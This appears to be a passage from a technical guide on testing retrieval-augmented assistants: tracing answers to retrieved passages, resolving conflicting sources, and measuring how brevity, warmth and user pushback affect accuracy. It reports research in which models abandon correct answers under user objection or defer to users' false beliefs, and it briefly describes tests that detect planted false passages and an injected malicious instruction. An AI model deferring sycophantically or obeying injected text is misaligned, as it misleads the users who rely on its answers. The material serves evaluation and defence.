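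The direction of an effect can be more consistent across models and experiments than the rate at which models follow the document. All 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested followed a passage more often when it was fluent, although the size of the increase varied enormously. In several of these experiments, models also followed the document less when their own answer was more confident or better known, with exceptions such as Qwen3-32B. Claims about what happens when one thing changes are closer to what the experiments measured than claims about a model's general preference.

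Artificial conflicts may also differ from those in real search results. Augenstein compares artificial test sets with passages retrieved for actual claims and finds that the artificial sets exaggerate how much knowledge conflicts matter and how often models go against the context. Such conflicts are rare in real retrieved text. Models made more use of real passages that closely matched the question or came from fact-checking pages, perhaps because those pages are direct and assertive. No single feature predicted when a model would fail to use a passage.

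A tester who wants to know what the bridge assistant will do in practice should therefore start with pages its own retriever returns and questions worded the way users ask about bridges. Two wordings of the question, two versions of the page and two source instructions combine into eight prompts, few enough to run them all. If the model answers 1934 in nearly all of them, the tester can say it follows this page over its memory of this bridge. If the answer changes with the wording of the question, the wording is part of what drives it.

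## Finding which retrieved passage carried the answer

A retriever usually fetches several passages, so a tester who knows the documents drove an answer may still not know which passage did. Suppose the bridge assistant's input contains five passages: the history page that gives 1934, a leaflet that puts the opening "in the early thirties", a newspaper article that gives 1931, and two pages about a canal. The assistant replies that the bridge opened in 1934. The tester can trace the year to a passage by varying the passages and measuring how likely the model is to give the same answer.

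### Removing one passage at a time

Leave-one-out scoring applies the leave-one-out effect to each passage in turn:

score of passage i = log P(answer | question, all passages) − log P(answer | question, all passages except i)

For each comparison, the tester feeds the model the original answer and reads off its probability instead of having the model write a new reply. This takes one run of the model per input. Suppose the probability of 1934 is 0.90 with all five passages and 0.15 without the history page. The history page's score is log(0.90 ÷ 0.15), or about 1.8. If removing a canal page lowers the probability only to 0.88, that page's score is about 0.02. The newspaper article's score is negative if 1934 becomes more likely without it.

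In a long reply, the tester can score a single statement by calculating its probability given the part of the reply before it. But if the assistant has already written 1934 in its first sentence, it can repeat the year in the third without the page, so the page will get a low score for the third sentence.

Scoring n passages takes n + 1 runs. Five passages take only six runs, but scoring every sentence of a long document takes a lot of compute.

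### Fitting scores to random subsets

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate all the scores together from a smaller number of runs. Their method treats each sentence as a source and works as follows:

1. The model answers with every source present, and the tester keeps that response.
2. A program draws a random subset of the sources, including each with a probability of one half, and deletes the others.
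3. The model calculates the probability p of the original response from that subset, and the program converts it to log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)).
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the program fits a linear formula to the results.

log-odds of the response ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is 1 if its source was present and 0 if it was absent. Each weight w is the source's score, the estimated change in log-odds from including it. Log-odds suit a linear formula better than probabilities do because they have no upper or lower limit.

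In the bridge example, suppose b is −3 and the weights are 4 for the history page, 1 for the leaflet and 0 for the rest. With all the passages present, the log-odds are 2, which is a probability of 88%. Without the history page, the log-odds are −2, a probability of 12%.

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and they fitted the formula with 32 subsets. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, so they used LASSO, a regression method that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works when only a few sources matter, and they found that this was usually true in summaries and question answering. Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica answer, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one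 alone.

ContextCite weights and leave-one-out scores can differ even when both are accurate, because they measure different effects. A leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one source from the full input, while a ContextCite weight measures a source's average effect when about half of the other sources are missing, much like a main effect in a factorial design.

### Reducing the number of model runs

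*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) presents faster ways to compute or approximate the leave-one-out score. Inputs that differ only in one passage share the text before it, so storing the model's calculations for that text saves about half the work without changing the scores. A second method scores whole paragraphs first, keeps the highest-scoring ones and scores only the sentences in those. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping two paragraphs takes 32 runs (11 for the paragraphs and 21 for the sentences) instead of 101. A third method uses a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer. Combining such methods made scoring more than 300 times faster in some cases.

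AttriBoT is faster than full leave-one-out testing, and its accuracy is measured by how well it finds the passages that score highest in that testing. It therefore reproduces any mistakes in leave-one-out scoring.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for a fixed number of passages, K, that contributed most to the answer. It divides the passages into groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits those in half and repeats until each group holds one passage. The group scores can be Shapley values, which it estimates by adding the groups in several random orders. With 200 passages, a K of 5 and five random orders, this takes roughly 300 runs, compared with 1,000 for estimating Shapley values passage by passage.

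The full method averages only the largest 20% or so of a group's contributions across the orders. It also scores each passage by several methods and keeps the highest score. These choices help find passages that matter only in certain combinations, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they can't be read as shares of the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B by planting texts that led it to a wrong answer. In one test, they added five false passages per question to a Wikipedia collection. In another, they inserted the same malicious instruction at five places in a long document. The table gives the share of returned passages that were planted and the time per answer.

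| Method | False passages found | Time | Instructions found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 33 s | 0.17 | 192 s |
| Shapley values | 0.82 | 152 s | 0.68 | 456 s |
| ContextCite | 0.83 | 180 s | 0.72 | 411 s |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 144 s | 0.94 | 404 s |
| Each passage alone | 0.87 | 1.8 s | 0.94 | 4.2 s |

The last method gives the model one passage at a time and calculates the probability of the wrong answer. It nearly matched TracLLM with about a hundredth of the computation. The test suits this method because each planted text could usually produce the wrong answer by itself. Leave-one-out scoring did so badly for the same reason, since four other planted texts remained after the tester removed one.

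### Backup passages and passages needed together

Testing passages one at a time fails when the answer needs two of them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from two texts, one stating that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text supports the conclusion by itself, so both get low scores when tested alone. Leave-one-out scoring handles this case well, since removing either text leaves the conclusion unsupported.

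A linear formula can give two passages the same weights whether either one is enough to support an answer or the model needs both. Suppose the model gives the answer in 90% of runs when it has enough support and in 5% when it doesn't. Fitting the formula to all four combinations of the passages, without LASSO's penalty, gives each passage a weight of 2.57 in both cases, and only the constant b differs.

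| Passages present | Either is enough: actual | Predicted | Both needed: actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| One | 90% | 71% | 5% | 16% |
| Both | 90% | 97% | 90% | 71% |

If either passage is enough, the formula predicts that removing one will lower the rate from 97% to 71%, but the rate stays the same. If the model needs both, the formula predicts that 16% of answers will survive removing one, but only 5% do.

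One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests could miss this because it measures whether the formula ranks random subsets in the right order. Here the rank correlation is 0.82 in both cases, even though the predictions are poor. Comparing predicted and actual probabilities on subsets left out of the fit would reveal the problem. For two suspected passages, running all four combinations is simpler.

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed two supporting passages, separately and together, for 51 multi-article HotpotQA questions where the search had found at least two. They scored Qwen3-8B's answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. Removing one supporting passage lowered the average score by 0.205, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493.

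The average joint loss is more than twice either average separate loss, but averaging across questions exaggerates the contrast. When Jain and Vedam compared the joint loss with the larger separate loss for each question, the average difference was only 0.046. So for a typical question, removing the more important passage caused nearly as much loss as removing both. Which passage was more important varied from question to question, which kept both separate averages low.

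In seven of the 51 questions (13.7%), removing either supporting passage alone didn't make the answer fail, but removing both did. This suggests that the model needed only one of the two, although Jain and Vedam call these cases "strong complementary" and take them as evidence that the passages are jointly necessary. In one of their examples, the model had to identify a book series from two articles, and it still named the right series with either article missing. Leave-one-out scoring would have given both articles a score near zero.

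### When the model already knows the answer

The model's own memory can also supply the information in a passage, and a tester can't delete that memory. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by training facts into one copy of a model and comparing it with the original. They trained copies of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. The training put much of the needed knowledge into the weights. With no passages to read, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

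For each of 1,987 questions, they then built a context from six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents held out of training, and used GPT-4o to join them into one text. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TokenShapley scores passages using the model's internal representations of the text, an approach that a later section covers.

Two of their measures test whether the highest-scoring passages were sufficient and necessary for correct answers in the original model, before the extra training:

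- **Sufficiency** = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) ÷ (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)
- **Necessity** = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top passages) ÷ (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

A sufficiency of 1 means the top passages alone provide the full benefit of the context, and a necessity of 1 means removing them eliminates that benefit. The table gives sufficiency and then necessity for the single top passage. The last column shows how similarly each method ranked the passages in the original and trained copies, where 1 means identical rankings.

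| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Agreement between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.53, 0.21 | 0.57, 0.07 | 0.39 to 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25, 0.38 | 0.51, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.07 | 0.34 to 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.86, 0.44 | 0.86, 0.25 | 0.34 to 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46, 0.06 | 0.49, 0.19 | 0.62, 0.05 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

TracLLM usually found the most useful passages, partly because its score includes how well each passage works alone, which is close to what sufficiency measures. In Qwen3-32B, its top passage recovered 86% of the benefit, but removing that passage reduced the benefit by only 25%, so the other five could largely replace it. The Llama figures are less reliable. Almost all of those for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are close to multiples of one eighth, as they would be if the context had helped Llama answer only a handful of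 extra questions.

Agreement between the copies was poor. The measure gives half its weight to the top-ranked passage, a quarter to the top two, and so on. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, and TracLLM's rankings scored only 0.34 to 0.37. Trinh and colleagues combined agreement with the geometric mean of sufficiency and necessity into an overall score, and TracLLM still did best on average because its passages were so useful.

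Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on what the model already knows. The lower scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM after training support this, though TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. But the low agreement may have other causes too. If several passages can replace one another, as the low necessity figures suggest, small changes could easily reorder them. Trinh and colleagues did not report a comparison with a copy trained on unrelated documents, or with a second round of scoring on the same model. Either would show how much the rankings change when the model has learned nothing relevant.

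Last, they tested whether the scores could show which passages the model had learned in training. They adapted each method to label a passage "in the weights" if its score was low and "from the context" if it was high. They used only questions that the trained copy could answer without passages and the original couldn't. The best result, from TokenShapley on Llama, was 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for random labelling.

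That failure is unsurprising because the trained copy could answer these questions with no context, so removing a passage would often make little difference, whether or not the passage came from the training documents. The correct labels also recorded where each passage came from, which may differ from where the model got its answer.

### What a near-zero score means

A passage can score near zero because it is irrelevant to the answer or because its information is already in the model's memory. Suppose the history page gives 1931, the same year as in the model's memory, and the model answers 1931 in 98% of runs with the page and 97% without it. The page scores 0.01, about the same as the canal pages, which never mention the bridge.

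Trinh and colleagues consider the page's low score an error because a faithful method should give a high score to a passage that contributes to a correct answer, even if the model's weights contain the same knowledge. They worry that a system using these low scores would discard the evidence a reader needs to verify the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds the sources that support it. They designed ContextCite for contributive attribution and specify that if a model answers from its training, the method should not attribute the answer to any part of the context. By that definition the history page's score is correct, because deleting the page's text has almost no effect, but the score should not be read as a measure of support. Reading the page, or having a program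 compare it with the answer, can show whether it supports 1931 without any ablation.

This reply answers most of the objection. Trinh and colleagues themselves distinguish the effect of a passage's text from the role of the knowledge in it, and removal measures only the first. But a near-zero score shows only that deleting the text has little effect. If the tester changes 1931 to 1934 in the passage and the answer changes to 1934, the passage controls the year despite its score. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B usually followed an altered passage even when it could produce the original claim from memory. Deleting the passages instead of altering them might have changed few of those answers.

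Three more runs can help explain a low score. Removing all the passages shows whether the model can answer from memory. If it can't, the tester can check whether another passage also supplies the answer. Giving the model only the passage being tested shows whether that passage is enough to produce the answer, but only if the model can't answer from memory. Changing the year in the passage shows whether the answer follows the passage when it conflicts with the model's memory.

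### What decides between passages that disagree

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the named source affects which of two conflicting passages a model follows. They gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product, so that memory could not favour either. They compared each model's probabilities for the two answers before and after adding source names to the tables, and ran each pair of tables in both orders.

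Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, and then individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, all the models favoured the social media answer, an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users increased the shift only to 34 points. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was 6 points and the models still favoured the government's answer. The models therefore responded mainly to the second copy of the text and very little to the second source.

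Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. All these results come from multiple-choice questions about bare tables, and Schuster and colleagues note that free-form answers might differ.

The copies don't have to be exact. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected web passages on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and gave four models passages that opposed their closed-book answers. Paraphrases of one passage changed 70% to 77% of the answers, depending on the model, while distinct passages changed 63% to 68%. But among the answers that changed, the change took more paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2 on average) than distinct passages (1.3 to 1.5). The paraphrased sets may also have been larger, since there were fewer than five real passages per side on average, and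 a larger set would have had more chances to change an answer.

Dividing a text into more passages can increase its influence on the answer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points in four small open models. Merging four records from different documents into one lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. In a further test that kept the number of slots, the labels and the total length constant, splitting still raised the supported answer's probability in all 16 comparisons.

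The researchers also measured the effect of extending a single record from 40 words to 160. In seven of eight comparisons, this helped less than splitting the 160 words into four records. The way a retriever splits its documents can therefore influence which answer the model gives, and testers who merge or split passages to make scoring easier may change the result they are studying.

Position also matters. Naphade found that models favoured the first passages. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise conflicting passages evenly, and used Shapley values to estimate each passage's share of the summary. There were about three passages per question, but when they described different things with the same name, the first had a 69% share in Llama-3.1-8B's summaries. A separate small model calculated these shares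 by default, so they mainly show how closely the summaries matched each passage. However, in a check using Llama's own probabilities, removing the highest-scoring passage had a larger effect than removing the lowest-scoring one.

If the bridge assistant's retriever returned three copies of the newspaper article, the model might well answer 1931 because the article was repeated. The tester can check by removing two copies, and then by swapping the order of the article and the history page.

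### Rewording and shortening passages

Repetition seems to matter much less when the passages don't conflict. In Jain and Vedam's main experiment, adding a second copy of a relevant passage left Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 58.5%, while removing that passage lowered it to 28.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 69% with the original passages, 67% with the copy and 48% without the passage.

Wording and length also had little effect in an experiment by Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*. They gave four models five Wikipedia pages for each of 2,391 questions, including at least one page that contained the answer. They shortened, summarised or rewrote the pages in 13 ways. For each version they measured answer retention, the share of pages containing the answer that still supported it. The table shows some results for Qwen3.5-9B.

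| Version of the pages | Length | Answer retained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 98.6% | 81.3% |
| Paraphrase by Llama | 105% | 99.2% | 81.2% |
| Half the words pruned by a program | 47% | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| Short summary written for the question by Llama | 1.7% | 95.2% | 80.8% |
| Snippet chosen by a sentence-ranking model | 3.5% | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| Snippet chosen by keyword search | 3.6% | 52.8% | 60.7% |

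The summaries and snippets are all under 4% of the original length, but accuracy differs by as much as 20 points between them, and it is higher for those that kept the answer more often. The pruned text was barely readable, yet it reduced accuracy by only about two points. Ross and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have credited a new format with improvements that came from keeping the answer more often.

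Accuracy fell less than retention did. With the keyword snippets, the model answered 60.7% of questions correctly, although only 52.8% of the answer-bearing pages still supported the answer. Memory probably accounts for part of the difference, since the model answered 40% of the questions with no documents. Some of the other four pages also contained the answer.

Mistral-Nemo was an exception. Its accuracy rose from 73.9% with the original pages to 77.9% with one set of summaries, even though the summaries retained slightly fewer answers. It also did worse with five copies of the page containing the answer (80.8%) than with one (84.8%), which suggests that long inputs lower this model's accuracy.

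Ross and colleagues didn't plant conflicting answers in the pages, so their results don't show that wording is unimportant when passages disagree. They do give the tester a reason to check that a passage still contains the answer before blaming its style or length for a changed answer. For example, a program that shortens the history page before the model receives it may remove 1934.

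## Testing the effect of style instructions

The instruction to answer in one confident sentence doesn't contain a year, so a tester can't test its effect by changing the year, as they could with a retrieved passage. The instruction can still affect the answer in several ways.

### How an instruction that names no answer can change one

A length limit can squeeze out a correction or a caveat, leaving the bridge assistant room for only one of the two years.

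A persona may change which source the model favours. A "supportive friend" might accept the user's date more readily than a "careful archivist" would.

A long style instruction can change how the model works on the question. If a chatty persona leads the model to write out its reasoning before answering, the answer may improve because of the reasoning rather than the tone.

A style instruction can also change the score without changing the answer. A friendly reply that gives the right year in a full sentence fails a test that accepts only a reply of exactly "1931".

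| Route | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| No room for a correction | Keep the limit, but allow one extra sentence |
| A different source favoured | Give each source its own year and see which year gains under each persona |
| Guidance on how to work | Use an equally long instruction about something else, such as spelling |
| Scoring | Score the same replies again by another method |

The tester can also have a program shorten replies that the model wrote without a length limit to one sentence. If the shortened replies usually give 1934 but the model gives 1931 when asked for one sentence, the limit changed the year the model chose as well as how much it could explain.

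### Setting up the test

A test of style instructions should keep the question and the documents the same. In a working RAG system, rewording the prompt may change the search results as well as the reply. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that paraphrases of one prompt can retrieve different documents, especially for questions that the model answers inconsistently. The tester should therefore run the search once, save the passages and paste them into every version of the prompt.

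Varying the instruction in steps helps distinguish an effect from chance. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) wrote four system prompts of increasing warmth for *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. GPT-4o-mini solved 91.5% of 1,319 maths problems with the least warm prompt, and 89.6%, 87.8% and 86.1% with the progressively warmer ones. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but it is a poor explanation for the total of 5.4 points.

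However, the steps changed more than warmth. The least warm prompt includes "Focus on accuracy" and an instruction to be concise, while the warmest doesn't mention accuracy and makes emotional connection the highest priority. Keeping the same sentence about accuracy in every prompt would better isolate the effect of warmth.

Each step also needs a control of the same length, which is easy to write for a persona because the tester can change a single word. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares 16 personas this way, without documents. The model gave the correct answer a lower probability with a negatively described student persona than with positively described personas. The average difference was statistically significant, but at 0.0027 it was too small for users to notice.

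The tester needs to score content and style separately. They can record the year given in the reply, then whether the reply mentions a disagreement, and then its length or warmth. The last score shows whether the model followed the style instruction. If replies to the "one sentence" prompt are still a paragraph long, the tester can't learn anything about the effect of brevity from an unchanged year.

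### Requests for brevity

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested how requests for brevity affected 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. It turned false stories from satirical websites and joke posts in English, French and Spanish into serious questions. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A model failed if it presented the invented story as fact.

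Each model received about 876 prompts without documents. Roughly half used neutral instructions, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and the rest asked for a brief or concise answer. Each instruction had several versions, and the brief ones closely resembled the neutral ones, so differences in prompt length or guidance probably mattered little.

Instructions to be brief made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false stories, after a correction for the number of tests. The largest drop in resistance was 20%. The other six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Max, showed no significant change.

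Models could be sensitive to brevity instructions without also deferring to users. All three Claude models did worse when asked to be brief, but in a separate test they did about as well when users stated false claims more confidently. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max did worse when users were more confident, but not when asked to be brief.

Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and such judges tend to prefer longer answers. To check for this bias, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed 50 brief-prompt replies and 50 neutral-prompt replies by hand and found three judging errors in each group. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain a 20% drop, but a sample of this size can't rule out a bias of a few points.

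Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that effective rebuttals usually need longer explanations. A model told to be brief must then either invent a short answer or seem unhelpful.

This explanation is plausible, but a four-word answer such as "No country planned that" can still rebut the story. The model may instead treat a request for a few words as a sign that a simple answer exists. Writing a long reply may also help the model work out that the story is false.

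Phare's questions could help test the first explanation, that short answers leave no room for a correction. Some questions contain a false premise, which the model has to reject. Others are ordinary questions with a satirical answer, such as that yoga is the second most common cause of death. The model doesn't need room for a correction on these, because any answer except the satirical one passes. If brevity does as much harm on the ordinary questions as on the false-premise ones, lack of room can't be the main cause. The published results for each model combine the two kinds, so they don't allow this comparison.

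The original test left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply and so might notice a false premise even when the reply has to be short. Berenstein (2025) reports results for them in a later release, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*. They were better at debunking explicit false claims but not significantly better at handling leading questions and subtle false premises. The newest flagship models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were not significantly more factual than their predecessors of 18 months earlier. Berenstein does not compare brief and neutral instructions, so the brevity result applies only to the 17 earlier models.

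### The dispute over warmth

Researchers disagree more sharply about warmth, though mostly about training models to be warm rather than instructing them to be. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 user-shared ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The final version appeared in *Nature* under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

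Training the models to be warmer raised their error rates by 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA (general knowledge), 5.4 on prompts about disinformation, 8.4 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 8.6 on MedQA (medical exam questions). The average increase was 7.4 points. When the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

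This larger gap suggests that warmth makes models favour the user, but some of it may come from measuring errors in percentage points. Warm training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5 on ordinary questions. The same multiplier would raise an error rate of 15% by about 6 points and one of 35% by about 10. The original models also made more errors when users stated false beliefs, so the gap in points could widen even if warmth had no special effect on deference to users.

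Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether reply length or the training process could explain the warm models' extra errors. Warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also trained three models on the same conversations in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The researchers concluded that warmth, rather than the training process, probably caused the extra errors.

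Shi and colleagues added the missing comparison, which was training on the same conversations with no change of tone. They collected 15,870 ChatGPT conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows four of their eleven tests, which come from the same question sets that Ibrahim and colleagues used. Each cell gives the change in score from training on the original replies, followed by the change from training on the warm rewrites, both in percentage points.

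| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | −16, −8 | +32, +34 | −26, −11 |
| TriviaQA | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
| MedQA | −2, −3 | −3, −4 | −10, −9 |

In eight of the twelve comparisons, the model trained on the original replies scored no higher than the one trained on the warm replies. In the other four, which were Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA and MedQA, the warm model scored 1 to 4 points lower, which could be chance with 500 questions per test. A tester who compared the warm models only with the untrained ones would have blamed warmth for losses, most of which also occurred in the models trained on the original replies.

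Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between long, varied training chats and short test questions. When they trained on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, most of the losses shrank, even with warm replies. But many of those examples came from the training sets of the same benchmarks, which would help in any tone. Tone still affected honesty, as measured by MASK. Training on uniformly warm replies lowered Llama's score by 23 points, while training on replies whose tone suited the subject lowered it by 8. For Qwen, the warm replies lowered the score by 9 points and the replies suited to the subject raised it by 20.

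These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The cold models also trained on ChatGPT conversations and mostly kept their accuracy. But they were larger, with at least 32 billion parameters where the size is public, and they trained on about a tenth as many conversations. Small models may lose more accuracy from this kind of training. In the earlier study, only Llama-8B did clearly worse on a general knowledge test after warm training.

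Each control also has a flaw. Many tests call for concise answers, and cold replies are concise, so training on them might hide damage from the training itself. The original ChatGPT replies differ from the warm ones in more than tone, because rewriting can also fix or introduce errors. A better control would use the same program to rewrite every reply in a neutral tone. Training the larger models on these neutral replies would address most of the disagreement.

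Shi and colleagues do little to challenge the finding about false beliefs, because they measured sycophancy with questions of opinion. Their untrained models already chose the user's view 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth could hardly have increased the rate.

### Warmth as an instruction

Tests that don't change the model's weights are more relevant to someone writing a system prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of their original models a warm system prompt. The losses were smaller and less consistent than after training, but they reached 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B when users stated false beliefs.

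Shi and colleagues tried this prompt on two smaller models and compared it with their least warm prompt. The results often went in opposite directions.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini: plain | GPT-4o-mini: warm | Llama-3.1-8B: plain | Llama-3.1-8B: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 91.5% | 84.6% | 39.0% | 64.6% |
| TriviaQA | 73.2% | 62.0% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 82.0% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 57.9% |
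| Medical-o1 (medical reasoning) | 60.9% | 63.3% | 43.4% | 21.7% |
| MASK (honesty) | 12.0% | 44.0% | 50.4% | 38.4% |

Llama's gain in maths probably doesn't come from warmth, since a shorter but even more emotional prompt left its score at 39.0%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the detailed prompt scaffolded the model's reasoning, but its roughly 150 words cover only tone and closeness, not how to solve problems. Length alone is also a doubtful explanation, because Llama scored 33.3% with another prompt about half as long. Perhaps the request to write naturally led Llama to show more of its working before giving a number. Counting the replies with written-out steps would test this, as would trying a 150-word prompt about something else.

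GPT-4o-mini's 11-point drop on TriviaQA may be partly due to the scoring method. Scoring required an exact match, which can reject a paraphrase of the right answer, as Shi and colleagues note. Having a judge score the same replies would show how many answers had changed in meaning.

Llama's medical results are better evidence that warmth itself can make answers less accurate. Its score on Medical-o1 fell from 43.9% with a mildly friendly prompt to 39.6%, 33.7% and 21.7% as the prompts became warmer. A judge compared the final answers with a reference, so the drop was not caused by a requirement for exact wording. Llama scored 45.0% with a long prompt that combined warmth with instructions to stay accurate, so prompt length is an unlikely cause. The decline appeared only in Llama, and not in GPT-4o-mini.

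### Style with retrieved documents present

Ibrahim, Shi, Le Jeune and their colleagues all tested models without retrieved documents. Few published tests vary the style of the answer when the input includes documents. Luo and colleagues instead vary the style of the document, presenting the same claim as a casual social media post, a short article or a formal paper. This changes how credible the document appears, but does not show how the assistant's own style affects its answer.

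*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a small test of style instructions. For 50 questions, the same model received the same retrieved passages and one of three instructions: answer in one short sentence, answer based on the context, or answer in detail with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 then judged how faithful each reply was to the passages.

The short replies scored higher than the detailed ones, but the detailed ones scored higher after adjusting for length. A short reply has fewer claims that could be unsupported. Suppose the passages support each claim with 95% probability, and a reply passes only if they support all of its claims. A reply with one claim would pass 95% of the time and a reply with five claims only 77%, even though the model used the passages equally well in both.

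This test measures whether the passages support a reply, not which source the model used when sources conflicted. It therefore can't show whether a request for brevity would change the bridge assistant's answer from 1931 to 1934.

The closed-book results can't settle that either. A retrieved page that refutes a false premise might make a short correction easier, and the harm from brevity could disappear. But if the page conflicts with the model's memory, a tight length limit might remove the only warning the user would have received. A warm persona might lead the model to favour the user over the page, or it might have no effect once the model has a page to rely on.

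The bridge test would keep the history page and the question fixed, leave out the user's remark and change only the length instruction. The figures below are invented.

| Instruction | 1934, with a mention of 1931 | 1934 alone | 1931 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| One sentence | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| One sentence, plus another if sources disagree | 45% | 35% | 20% |

The length limit barely changes which year the assistant chooses. It chooses 1934 in 80% of replies without the limit and 75% with it, but it almost stops mentioning 1931 when the limit applies. The third instruction allows an extra sentence, and the mention returns, which suggests that the limit had left no room for it. But that instruction also hints that the sources might disagree, and the hint alone could have prompted the mention. A fourth version should allow a second sentence without giving a reason.

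## Testing the effect of user pressure

The remark "I'm sure it was 1934" gives a year, expresses certainty, and makes the user the source of the claim. The user will also read the reply. Any of these four factors could lead the assistant to answer 1934, so a tester has to vary them separately.

| Part of the pressure | Two versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Doubt or agreement | "Please answer again." / "I think that's wrong." |
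| Asserted answer | "I think that's wrong." / "I think that's wrong. It was 1934." |
| Support | "It was 1934." / "It was 1934. The date is carved on the bridge." |
| User as source | "I think it was 1934." / "Someone I met thinks it was 1934." |
| User as audience | The same message, with the model told that the user will, or will not, see its reply |

The first two comparisons need a conversation in which the assistant has already answered 1931. The others also work before it has answered.

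### Doubt and the asserted answer

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of a user expressing doubt from the effect of a user asserting an answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 general knowledge questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation with different second messages from the user.

| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
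|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement | 8 | 2 |
| Objection only | 71 | 12 |
| A wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Objection and a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| The correct answer | 10 | 57 |
| Objection and the correct answer | 15 | 65 |

(Most of the 15 right answers "lost" after the user gave the correct one are scoring errors.)

Doubt alone can make the model abandon an answer, although Tran concludes that only the asserted answer has an effect. After an objection alone, the model abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers, nearly as many as after a stated wrong answer. Tran's conclusion fits the corrections better, since an objection alone corrected 12 answers while the correct answer alone corrected 57. An asserted answer mainly helps the model find the right replacement.

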